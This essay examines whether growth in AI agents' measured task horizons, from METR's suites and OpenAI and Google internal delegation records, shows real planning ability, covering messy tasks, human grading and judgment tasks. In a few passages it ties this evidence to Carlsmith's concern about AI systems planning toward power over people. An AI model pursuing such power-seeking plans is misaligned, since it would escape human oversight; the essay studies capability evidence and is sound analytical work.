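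Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* supports this second reading. It found that progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and maths, and warned that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. A fourth measure, based on unusual machine learning problems that models tackle without external tools, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had too little early data to rule out a change of pace. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that set-up. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) makes a similar argument about physical work, that agents owe some of their success in software to conditions that other domains only partly meet.

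The office-work results are the best evidence that automatic scoring does not explain all of the improvement. People judged those responses, and the models still improved across a wide range of jobs. This is consistent with a general ability, at least for written work, but it does not show that the ability includes planning, because the models could produce much of this work in a single response.

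The two readings are compatible, because training on checkable tasks could also produce skills that carry over to other fields. But in a field with slow, expensive or ambiguous feedback, horizons should grow about as fast as in software if agents have a general planning ability, and more slowly if their training gains are narrow. Computer use has short horizons, but it can't settle this because software scores most of that work too. Tesla's self-driving data come from real roads and show much slower growth, but they describe a specialised driving system rather than a language model agent working in a new field.

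## Messy tasks, human grading and judgment

METR's tasks are tidier than much of the work people do, even in software. As Lee wrote in Understanding AI, they are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, like the tasks in most AI benchmarks. Kwa and colleagues described the differences in more detail. A program scores every task, so the instructions must specify the form of the answer, which leaves less room for open-ended choices and value judgments. No task involves dealing with another autonomous agent. Few involve a resource that can run out, and very few punish a single mistake, partly because collecting human baselines for such tasks would cost more. The environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it.

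An AI system seeking power over people would face messy conditions. If long task horizons depend on tidy tasks, they are weaker evidence of the kind of planning Carlsmith worries about.

### Sixteen messiness factors

Kwa and colleagues first noticed in records of agents' runs that agents did badly when they had no easy way to check their work, such as running a test. Two of the hardest tasks for their length, "blackbox" and "symbolic regression", involve guessing a hidden function when each observation of its behaviour takes a lot of effort.

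Agents also tended to assume they knew how to do something and looked for information only after failing. In one task, the instructions mentioned a local file explaining how to send requests to another program. Agents typically guessed the request format and read the file only after getting an error. In another task, they had to open a file with an unknown text encoding. Even the best models tried one encoding after another, and Kwa and colleagues never saw an agent run the standard command that would have identified the right one.

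To find out whether this was a general pattern, they drew up a list of 16 factors that they thought were typical of real work and likely to affect agents. Two contractors and a researcher marked which factors were present in each HCAST and RE-Bench task. A task's messiness score is the number of factors it has, from 0 to 16. The factors fall into five rough groups:

| Source of the mess | Factors |
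|---|---|
| Success is hard to judge | Scoring is not fully automatic; the instructions leave out part of what counts; the result has to serve an unstated purpose; the task provides no way to check an answer partway through |
| Mistakes are costly | A resource can run out; the starting state is hard to restore; an early mistake can permanently lower the score |
| The situation changes | The environment changes by itself; it is hard to tell which effects the agent caused; an opponent exploits weaknesses; several processes need coordinating in real time |
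| The work is real or unfamiliar | The task comes from real life and nobody has simplified it; the agent has to gather information it could not already know; an unusual constraint makes the task much harder |
| The agent has to change itself | The agent must modify itself or build itself a new tool; it must permanently improve its own performance on many kinds of task |

Some of the definitions are quite exact. For example, a task allows irreversible mistakes if a fairly weak but qualified person would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering their score in the first half of the work. Other definitions depend on common sense. If a task asks for a good small language model and sets a target for accuracy, a model that takes a minute to produce each word might hit the target and still be useless. The task counts as having an unstated purpose only if the scoring would penalize such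 a model.

The average messiness score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so even the messiest tasks in the suite are less messy than research. The score also gives every factor the same weight, so a limit on the number of guesses and an opponent who looks for weaknesses each add one point.

### A clean task made messier

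Kwa and colleagues also made a messier version of one HCAST task. In the original, the agent has to search nested folders for a fact, such as how many tasks the best agent completed according to "the AR report". For the messier version, they replaced the folder names with random numbers and gave the files names like "final" or "my_file". They also replaced the question's reference to the report with a statement that the answer was somewhere in the folders.

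Baseliners took 24 minutes on the original and 53 minutes on the messier version. On METR's curve, the longer time predicts a lower success rate for agents, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question called the document the "AR report", but its name was the "ARA report", so o1 often searched for the wrong name, found nothing and guessed. The messier version gave no name, so o1 looked more widely and found the document more often.

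The improvement could be due to chance, since there were only about a hundred runs in total. The change more than doubled the time people needed, but there is no sign that it hurt o1's performance. A task can look messy to a person without being harder for an agent, which can search every file in a folder at once.

### Lower success, similar trend

Across the whole suite, agents did worse on messier tasks. Kwa and colleagues compared the success rate on each HCAST task with the rate expected for its length. Each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain.

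Given the average slope on METR's suite, one extra point of messiness lowers a 50% chance of success about as much as making the task one and a half times as long. Five extra points would reduce the chance to about 10%, as would making the task 14 times as long. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, they would need about 14 months to make up the difference.

This conversion is rough, and it fails beyond a little over six points, where the predicted success rate would be negative. Kwa and colleagues chose the factors partly because they seemed to cause trouble for the models of the time, which may exaggerate the effect and makes the score less reliable for much older or newer models. Messier tasks also tend to be longer, and the suite has very few short, messy ones, so the effects of messiness and length are hard to separate.

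Some tasks are hard for AI models in general for reasons other than length. When one model did worse on a task than the task's length predicted, other models tended to as well, with an average correlation of 0.38. Messiness could explain this shared difficulty, but so could a need for unusual knowledge.

The trend over time looked similar for messy and clean tasks. Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier half and a cleaner half. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. The researchers found no plateau in the messier half, where GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had scored zero.

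Equal gains in percentage points can mean faster progress on the messier tasks, where agents succeeded less often. A rise from 5% to 45% multiplies the odds of success by about 16, while a rise from 45% to 85% multiplies them by about 7. Because time horizons grow with the odds, a horizon for the messier tasks alone might have been shorter but have grown at least as fast.

### Which result should have been the headline

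Witkin thinks METR should have publicised the graph for the messier half of the tasks, on which no model in the study had a success rate above 30%. Witkin argues that these tasks are more realistic, so there is a strong case for treating this finding as METR's main result. Witkin also thinks the study would have had much less impact if METR had publicised that graph instead.

METR's best answer is that the original paper's main claim concerns growth, and success rates grew at a similar pace on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks. METR also disclosed in the paper's introduction that agents do much worse on messier tasks.

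The 30% figure is also low partly because of task length, which a time horizon already takes into account. The figure covers tasks of all lengths, and the messier ones tend to be longer. On messier tasks shorter than an hour, the success rate rose by 40 percentage points, so it had reached at least 40% by May 2025.

A higher messiness score does not necessarily mean that a task is more realistic. Only one of the 16 factors is whether the task comes from real life. Another adds a point if the agent has to improve its own general abilities, which few employers ask of a software engineer. Fixing a bug in a project with thorough tests is real work but would probably score low.

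METR found a similar trend among tasks with messiness scores up to 8, but that does not establish a similar trend for work that would score 12. The comparison also ends in May 2025, when the best model, o3, had a horizon of under two hours. If later gains came mainly from training on tasks that software can check, progress on clean and messy tasks could have diverged since then.

Witkin is right that a horizon on METR's suite, taken alone, makes agents look more capable of real work than they are. But a single success rate is a poor replacement, since it depends on how many long tasks the suite contains. A separate horizon for the messier tasks would be more informative than either.

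### When people grade the work

METR's messiness analysis still relies mostly on algorithmic scoring, in which automatic tests alone determine whether an agent succeeded. The alternative is holistic grading, in which a person judges whether the work is usable.

Kwa and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on six issues from METR's own code repository, and the maintainers graded the attempts on the same scale they used for the baseliners. On three of the issues, every attempt by every model scored zero, meaning the work was wrong and needed fundamental changes. The best model, o1, averaged about 0.29 across all six. It did well on two, one of which required only adding a missing step that creates a folder.

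When contractors graded the same attempts, their scores had correlations of only 50 to 60% with one another, compared with 88 to 91% for maintainers. Contractors also took eight minutes per attempt, while maintainers took three and a half. People who don't know a project have trouble judging whether a change belongs in it, as well as making the change.

Human grading takes a lot of time even when graders work quickly. TH1.1 has 162 tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench. Grading six runs of each at three and a half minutes per run would take about 57 hours per model. The issues in METR's repository were mostly small, and work that takes a person a week would take much longer to review. This helps explain why studies with human graders tend to be small.

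METR compared grading by automated tests with grading by human review in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025). An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the human-written tests on 38% of them, but none of its work was usable as submitted. Common faults included inadequate tests, poor formatting and low code quality. With only 18 tasks, the true share of usable work could be above 10%, but it is very unlikely to be near 38%.

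A larger study followed in March 2026. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) examined AI-written solutions to issues from SWE-bench Verified. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, which maintainers merge if they accept it. The Decoder reports that four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, and would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

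One maintainer may reject a change that another would accept. To account for this, the researchers also had maintainers review human-written changes and used the results to adjust the agents' scores. For example, if maintainers accepted 70% of the human-written changes and 35% of the AI-written ones, the agents' adjusted acceptance rate would be 50%. About half of the passing changes still failed after this adjustment.

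The share of agents' work that maintainers would merge was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, according to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports that maintainers rejected between half and two thirds of passing changes, depending on the model.

Some rejections concerned code quality, which may be partly a matter of taste. Others were for changes that passed the tests but broke unrelated code or did not do their main job. Those are clear failures, but a time horizon based on similar tests would count them as successes.

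The agents in this study date from mid-2024 to mid or late 2025, before the models with horizons of 12 hours or more. They had only one attempt and could not respond to a reviewer's comments as a human developer would. METR therefore does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the models can do. It concludes that a naive reading of benchmark scores can lead people to overestimate how useful agents are without further prompting or human feedback.

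No simple correction turns these rejections into a shorter time horizon, because the result depends heavily on how often maintainers reject short, simple changes. If maintainers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, an agent would produce usable work at most half the time even on the shortest tasks, so it would have no meaningful 50% horizon. If they rejected only a fifth, the horizon would be the task length at which the agent passes the tests 62.5% of the time, which is about half the original horizon on a curve like GPT-5's.

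The study also suggests that agents' work may be improving more slowly by the maintainers' standards than by the benchmark's, though daily.dev notes that this finding is weaker than the main one. If this finding is correct, it matters more for forecasts than the gap itself, because a growing gap would mean that the benchmark overstates the speed of progress. The similar trends on METR's messier and cleaner tasks are evidence against a growing gap, but most of those results come from automatic scoring.

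### Judgment tasks in 2026

Newer models have been tested on work where no set of tests could determine whether the result is good. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5* (METR, June 2026) describes how the Anthropic model performed on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model had completed in METR's earlier tests, and the tasks were not hard enough to reveal the limit of its abilities.

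The same model did worse on a separate, more open-ended research task, where it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. It also misread subtle instructions on some of the difficult software tasks. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The research task shows that a model can be very good at reaching a target and still choose the wrong one, though a single task can't show how common such mistakes are.

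METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks before its release in September 2026. According to the *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5* (METR, 2026), these included a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which is based on a collection of rated arguments. An agent can time each speedrun attempt to see whether it has improved, but it has to judge an argument's quality without any such measurement.

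Newsroom America, drawing on MIT Technology Review's report, describes two of the judgment tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments.

METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, including the best ones, which came from newer models such as Opus 5.5. METR still rated these models "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

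How bad this result is for the models depends on how people would have done. Researchers discard many of their own ideas, and METR's staff might also reject most designs by human applicants. The study of SWE-bench changes dealt with this problem by having maintainers review human work alongside the AI's. METR's researchers know well what makes an evaluation useful to METR, but another organisation might prefer different designs. Their verdict is good evidence that the models could not yet do this part of METR's work, but weaker evidence about research judgment in general.

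The models did worse than people on the philosophical arguments, which had a human comparison. The standard of correctness is a problem here, because if a good score means agreeing with expert ratings, a model loses marks whenever it disagrees with the experts, even when it is right. Experts usually have better judgment than this objection suggests, but the objection becomes more serious as models improve.

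In comments to MIT Technology Review, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations. Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and thought that a fuller understanding would take much more work. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, said that such tasks are inherently much harder to study and "especially to quantify", as Faisal reports. Putz expects that establishing trends on them will remain difficult.

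Faisal nevertheless concludes that AI is improving far more slowly at work where nobody can say what a good result looks like. The judgment tasks don't support that, because they show only that models perform worse on such work, and models could still be improving at it quickly. Models went from "clearly below" to "borderline above" METR's bar in roughly the same year that the longest measured time horizon grew from about five hours to about 40. Verbal grades have no unit, so we can't tell which improvement was larger. There are also few judgment tasks, and adding or removing one could change the overall impression.

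### Working without clear feedback

Agents have trouble with hidden functions, code review and evaluation design because they get little clear, fast feedback. An agent guessing a hidden function is penalized for each test of its guess. An agent fixing a bug may pass all the tests it can run and never learn what the maintainer disliked. An agent designing an evaluation can't quickly find out whether researchers would want to use it.

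Without feedback, an agent could fail because it can't correct mistakes it doesn't know about. It could also fail because its training prepared it less well for such tasks. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

If agents mainly lack information during the task, a reviewer's comments should fix much of the problem. If they have never learned to recognise good work, they may correct the faults a reviewer points out but make similar ones in the next task. Researchers could test which explanation fits better by returning rejected changes to the agents with the maintainers' comments, then giving them new issues from the same project. They could put human developers through the same process for comparison.

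AI models sometimes do well when people grade their work. In the study of office work by Mertens and colleagues, people accepted most of the models' responses. But those models were answering a clear request. They did not have to decide what to work on, or continue for days without knowing whether their approach was working.

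## Records of work delegated to agents inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies use their own agents for research, and their records of this work show how agents perform on tasks that nobody designed as tests. A researcher might ask an agent to repair a broken experiment. The company then estimates how long the task would have taken a person and records whether the agent finished without help. With enough tasks, it can calculate success rates for different task lengths, much as METR does.

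In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's results suggest a much higher rate. GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks, so it should complete roughly 90% of tasks of this length if its success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's does.

### How OpenAI measures success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, describes the company's early method. OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI system that examines and categorizes records of agents' work, to judge whether each task had succeeded. It measured difficulty by the estimated time a human would take, without timing anyone. It excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and its graph of success rates omitted any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

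Leaving out uncertain outcomes could bias the results in either direction, because researchers may not say so when they throw away an agent's failed work or use its successful work.

The September success rates also included tasks on which people had helped. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI published a second report on 18 November, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, which used an updated method and gave success rates without intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the main results:

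| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success without help is the right figure to compare with METR's, since nobody helps the agents in METR's tests. But an intervention doesn't always mean the agent would have failed. A researcher may correct a mistake the agent would soon have noticed, or may change their mind about what they want, which doesn't happen in METR's tests because the agents have complete instructions from the start.

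How closely people supervise agents also affects the figure. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had, on average, a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Someone watching four agents has less time to interrupt any of them, so some of the rise in unaided success could come from researchers leaving agents alone on tasks where they would once have stepped in.

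In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the system gets human direction, this is compatible with completing only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone, but the "few days" in the announcement can't be read as a time horizon in METR's sense.

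### Which tasks agents complete

Success varied widely by type of work. EconoTimes reports that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a trained model and delivering its output to users).

Udinmwen (2026), writing for TechRadar, describes the second result as a 75% failure rate. That goes too far, since agents may have completed some of the remaining tasks with help.

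The two kinds of task differ in length, which could partly explain the difference. But monitoring may also be easier for an agent than its length suggests, because a person can spend hours watching a training run without taking many steps that depend on one another. Writing code that has to work within a large existing system seems to involve more of these dependent steps.

The records contain little evidence about agents deciding what research to do. For its September report, OpenAI sorted agents' output into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results, and communicating them. Agents' output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. OpenAI's staff still set the priorities and decided which ideas to pursue.

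Planning may make up a small share of agents' output because researchers rarely ask them to choose a research direction, rather than because they plan badly. However, some OpenAI staff doubted that agents would choose well, criticising their research judgment and complaining about "AI slop" in interviews, according to The Rundown AI. They credited people with the ideas sampled from the development of GPT-6 Astra, but thought that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

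Researchers still found the agents very useful. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. An agent can save a lot of work even if it isn't reliable enough to work unsupervised for several hours.

### Changes in what researchers delegate

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% may not be due entirely to improved ability. If researchers learned which tasks agents can handle and stopped giving them the others, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same.

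An agent's overall success rate can also fall when the agent is replaced by a better one. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones, and four fifths of its tasks are routine. Its overall success rate is 52%. A better agent succeeds on 70% of routine tasks and 30% of difficult ones, but researchers trust it more, so they make half of its tasks difficult. Its overall success rate is 50%.

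Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this problem, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. The mix of tasks could certainly have changed as researchers used agents more. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. Some of that increase came from causes other than heavier use, such as a shift to more expensive models.

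To separate improvements in agents from improvements in how researchers delegate, OpenAI could save a sample of researchers' requests, along with the state of the code at the time, and give the same requests to each new model. This would be more like a benchmark, but the tasks would be work that somebody needed done.

### Google's findings

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety and security report for the model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. It found that agents were automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

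Naam also used data on Google's internal work from documents the company published with the same model. The comparison implies that Google's agents had a horizon of about nine minutes at the 80% success rate.

### How Naam compares company work with METR's chart

Naam argued on 21 November that this data contradicts extrapolations from METR's chart. Naam compared company horizons with two forecasts, both at 80% success. One comes from the *AI 2027* scenario, and analysts infer the other from Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores for models that METR hasn't measured.

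| Forecast of the 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's | Compared with Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from ECI, for matching models | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| Inferred from ECI, for the best model on 1 September | 133 times | 177 times |

The last row shows how short the company horizons are. The best model's inferred horizon is 26.7 hours, or 1,602 minutes. Dividing that by 133 gives 12 minutes for OpenAI, and dividing it by 177 gives nine minutes for Google.

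OpenAI's published success rates give a similar result. METR's curve has two unknowns, the 50% horizon and the slope, so two success rates determine it. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the two-to-four-hour band is about 170 minutes and that of the four-to-eight-hour band is about 339. In October the failure rate was 54% in the shorter band and 65% in the longer one, which gives odds of failure of 1.17 and 1.86. Doubling the task length therefore multiplied the odds of failure by 1.58, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.66. The resulting curve has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes.

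Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. Benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark as success or failure, which favours clear-cut tasks even within computer science. The earlier messiness results make this plausible, since five extra messiness factors reduced success about as much as making a task 14 times as long.

*AI 2027* forecast too much progress even on METR's own tasks. When tdo posted GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, another LessWrong user replied that the scenario's faster-than-exponential curve showed four hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February, reached a little over one hour. Much of the 111-fold gap therefore comes from overestimating benchmark progress, and that part is not evidence of how benchmarks compare with company work.

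### Whether the gap is growing

Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast predicted, and concluded that the gap is widening every month. If so, METR's doubling times would be a poor guide to progress on real work.

The success rates in OpenAI's two bands can't establish this. Agents complete 80% of tasks only when the tasks are far shorter than two hours, so the 80% horizon depends on how the curve continues outside the bands. The calculation below first fits a separate slope for each month and then uses GPT-5's slope on METR's tasks, about 0.82, for both months.

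| OpenAI's horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, separate slopes | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80%, separate slopes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 80%, GPT-5's slope | 6.5 minutes | 27 minutes | 3.4 months |

The same four success rates are consistent with an 80% horizon that hardly grew and with one that grew as fast as METR's headline trend. Success rates on tasks that take a few minutes would help decide between these readings.

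If OpenAI's classifier misjudges task lengths, putting some short tasks in the long bands and some long tasks in the short ones, the success rates in the bands become more alike. The curve then looks flatter than it should, which makes the estimated 80% horizon too short.

Horizons of 9 to 16 minutes also fall in the range where Fithian found that METR's longer tasks are barely harder for AI than its shorter ones. If the same is true of delegated work, small changes in success rates could produce large changes in these horizons.

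The 50% horizon is closer to OpenAI's data and less sensitive to the slope. In March, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14 times OpenAI's 51 minutes. In the autumn, METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra was about 18 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes. These comparisons involve different companies' models and different METR suites, but they suggest a large gap that is growing slowly, if at all.

### Does the gap depend on the ECI?

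In an addendum, Naam responds to the objections that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some delegated tasks may be impossible.

The ECI is a weak basis for exact ratios. Lewis compares it with IQ, where a gain of 15 points needn't represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale. The size of each step depends on the assumptions used to build the index. A conversion that works for models METR has measured may therefore fail for the stronger models for which analysts need it.

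The general size of the gap doesn't depend on the ECI, because METR's own results give a similar ratio. If GPT-6 Astra has a slope like GPT-5's, its 40-hour horizon at 50% success corresponds to a little over seven hours at 80%. That is about 27 times the 16 minutes calculated from OpenAI's October data, not far below Naam's ratio of 33 for matching models.

The ratios of 133 and 177 do depend on it. The inferred horizon of 26.7 hours is almost four times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Naam also compares it with work inside companies that may not have been using the model in question.

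Directly measured 80% horizons suggest a smaller gap. Opus 4.6's horizon of a little over an hour was about five times the 13 minutes calculated for OpenAI in March, or about ten times if the calculation uses GPT-5's slope. METR's 80% figures are sensitive to careless failures on easy tasks, which probably made Opus 4.6's horizon too short. Any single ratio at 80%, whether 5 or 33, is hard to defend.

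### Is Anthropic far ahead?

If the best model on 1 September came from Anthropic, part of the gap in Naam's last row would come from the difference between Anthropic's models and its competitors'. Matching the models removes that difference, and the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Anthropic's lead could therefore explain why some of Naam's ratios are so large, but not the whole gap.

Anthropic's delegated work might show longer horizons, but Naam complains that the company has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, and Naam uses little of what it has released. Anthropic does publish a related measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. According to The Rundown AI, that share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August.

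This measure can't be converted into a time horizon. It tracks how much of the company's work Claude does, weighted by human working time, and Claude could lead a large share of that work by doing many short tasks. The measure also counts supervised work and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI instead measures how often agents succeed at the tasks they receive.

### Impossible tasks

Researchers sometimes ask for things that can't be done, because an idea doesn't work, a file no longer exists, or the agent lacks permission to use a system it needs. If the classifier counts these tasks as failures, even a perfect agent would have a success rate below 100%.

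Impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If a fifth of the tasks in each of OpenAI's two bands were impossible, the agents' October success rates on the remaining tasks would be 57.5% and about 44%. The 80% horizon would then be 44 minutes instead of 16, and Naam's 33-fold gap would shrink to about 12-fold. If a tenth were impossible, the horizon would be 26 minutes.

METR's suite has fewer problems of this kind, because people have completed many of its tasks and METR removes or repairs faulty ones. But removing impossible tasks also removes a real part of research. People can often recognise an impossible request and explain the problem. An agent that does the same has done something useful, and arguably planned well, even though it hasn't completed the task, so the fairest comparison would count a correct explanation as a success.

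### Whose time OpenAI estimates

The gap may also arise because METR and OpenAI count human time differently. METR's times are for someone new to the project, whereas OpenAI's estimates are for "a human". If that means a researcher who already knows the code, a task that OpenAI puts at one hour could be several hours by METR's measure.

In the earlier comparison on METR's own repository, outside baseliners took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on four small jobs. If the same ratios applied to OpenAI's 16 minutes, that figure would rise to between 80 minutes and almost five hours, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between twofold and sevenfold.

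This correction is rough and probably too large for tasks of several hours, but its possible effect is large enough that Naam's comparison should account for it. OpenAI could check the correction by asking both its own researchers and outside contractors to estimate how long the same sample of tasks would take.

This would help explain the gap, but it would not make agents any more useful to OpenAI, because a company deciding whether to delegate a job cares how long its own staff would take.

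### How much harder delegated tasks would have to be

The work that OpenAI's researchers delegate may be harder for agents than METR's tasks of the same length, which could explain part of the gap.

In METR's curves, success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a modest drop in success can shorten a horizon considerably. With GPT-5's slope, if an agent's success rate on tasks of a given length falls from 80% to 70%, its 80% horizon shrinks by about half. A 33-fold gap would require a fall from 80% to about 19%. If delegated tasks are only somewhat harder than METR's tasks of the same length, that can explain part of the gap between METR's results and OpenAI's, but most of it must have other causes.

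## Whether completing longer tasks shows more planning

To treat a longer horizon as evidence of more planning in Carlsmith's sense, someone has to accept an argument with four steps:

1. Longer tasks contain more decisions that depend on one another.
2. An agent needs a plan to get such decisions right.
3. An agent that completes longer tasks therefore does more planning.
4. An agent that can plan its way through these tasks can also plan towards open-ended aims, such as gaining power.

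### Do longer tasks contain more dependent decisions?

METR's rule that a task must not split easily into independent pieces gives some support to the view that completing longer tasks shows more planning. Its January note accordingly describes a time horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that an AI can replace half the time.

Serial work need not involve many decisions, though. Working out a long division to 500 decimal places by hand takes hours, and a second person can't easily help. Each digit depends on the remainder from the one before, but there is nothing to decide. The computer scientist Deborah Raji has pointed out more generally that a task isn't necessarily harder because it takes longer.

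In their 2025 essay *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis criticize the use of human time more broadly. The time people need to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade, so it is unclear how long a task songwriting is. They think someone could assemble two reasonable sets of tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, such that GPT-4 would get half of each right.

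METR's rule handles the word-counting example, since ten people could each count a tenth of the passage, but it doesn't address the prediction about GPT-4. Later evidence makes that prediction plausible, because horizons for computer use turned out to be 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Horizon length clearly depends on the choice of tasks. This matters less when comparing models on the same suite, because the tasks are long for the same mix of reasons for every model.

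Some of METR's tasks are long because they require a lot of knowledge. In one, the agent has to find two inputs for which a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns data into short codes, produces the same code. The agent needs to know the published attacks on the original algorithm and adapt one of them. Rein told AXRP that this task perhaps depended more on expertise than on taking many actions in sequence. He also estimated, in September 2025, that models took something like 10 to 50 actions on the longer tasks, with a lot of reasoning before each. On an eight-hour task, each action would then replace, on average, between 10 and 48 minutes of a person's work. The model may make some of the person's decisions in its reasoning, but it may skip others by writing in one go what a person would build up in stages.

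*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties of a task that human time combines. The first is the smallest number of actions that could complete the task. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes at least eight, from the first search to the checkout. The second is depth, the number of nested goals or branching decisions. A fixed sequence has a depth of one however many actions it contains, while a task of the form "if A holds, do B, otherwise do C, then merge the results" has a depth of three.

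One of METR's longest tasks is to write software that matches payments arriving from different time zones and in different currencies, under rules that take about 3,000 words to describe. Marcus and Davis report that experts needed 23 hours and 37 minutes on average. Some of that time must have gone to decisions that affect one another and some to handling the number of rules, but the total doesn't show how much went to each.

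Filan suggested a measure that comes closer to depth, recalled from a reinforcement learning paper by Cassidy Laidlaw. The first round of calculation finds an agent's best action if all its later actions are random. The second finds its best action if it chooses later actions by the first round's method, and so on. The number of rounds needed to perform well predicts how hard the environment is for a learning system. If one round is enough, the agent barely has to coordinate its present choice with later ones, however long the task lasts. The number of rounds would be very hard to calculate for a real software project, because the calculation requires a fixed score and a way to work out what would follow from each possible action.

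The link between task length and the number of dependent decisions is most reliable when the tasks differ greatly in length. Picking a shell script out of four file names takes one decision, while building a payment system takes many. We can only guess whether a 40-hour task contains five times as many dependent decisions as an eight-hour task.

### Do dependent decisions need a plan?

Two of the RE-Bench tasks in METR's original suite make very different demands on an agent, though both count as eight hours long. In one, the agent has to minimize the running time of a program that fine-tunes a language model, without changing what the program does. It can make a change, time the result, and then keep or undo the change.

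In the other, the agent has to choose the size of a language model and the number of training steps for a training run of 5 × 10¹⁷ calculations. It may experiment only with runs of less than 10¹⁶, so the target run is more than fifty times as large as any it can try. Part of its score depends on how accurately it predicts the result, and it can't check that prediction before submitting.

A simplified example shows how much feedback matters. Suppose a task requires ten choices, each with four options, only one of which is right. If the agent can test each choice before moving on, it needs at most 40 tries and 25 on average, even if it knows nothing about the problem. If it gets only one test, at the end, it has to choose among more than a million combinations. An agent that understands the problem well enough to make each choice correctly 90% of the time would get all ten right on only 35%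 of attempts.

Completing the version with frequent tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent has a good model of the problem, while completing the other version is strong evidence, even though people might take equally long on both.

Blind search works less well on real software than in this example. A program can be edited in countless ways, and nearly all random edits break it, so an agent that makes progress by trial must already be proposing plausible edits, which requires some model of the program. Frequent feedback reduces how far ahead the agent has to look, but it still has to look ahead to some extent.

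METR's standard example of a long task is debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new fault. This is closer to speeding up a program than to predicting a large training run, because the agent has to remember what it has tried but doesn't have to foresee later faults while it repairs the first. The 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 also depended heavily on a few optimisation problems, where an agent can measure its progress.

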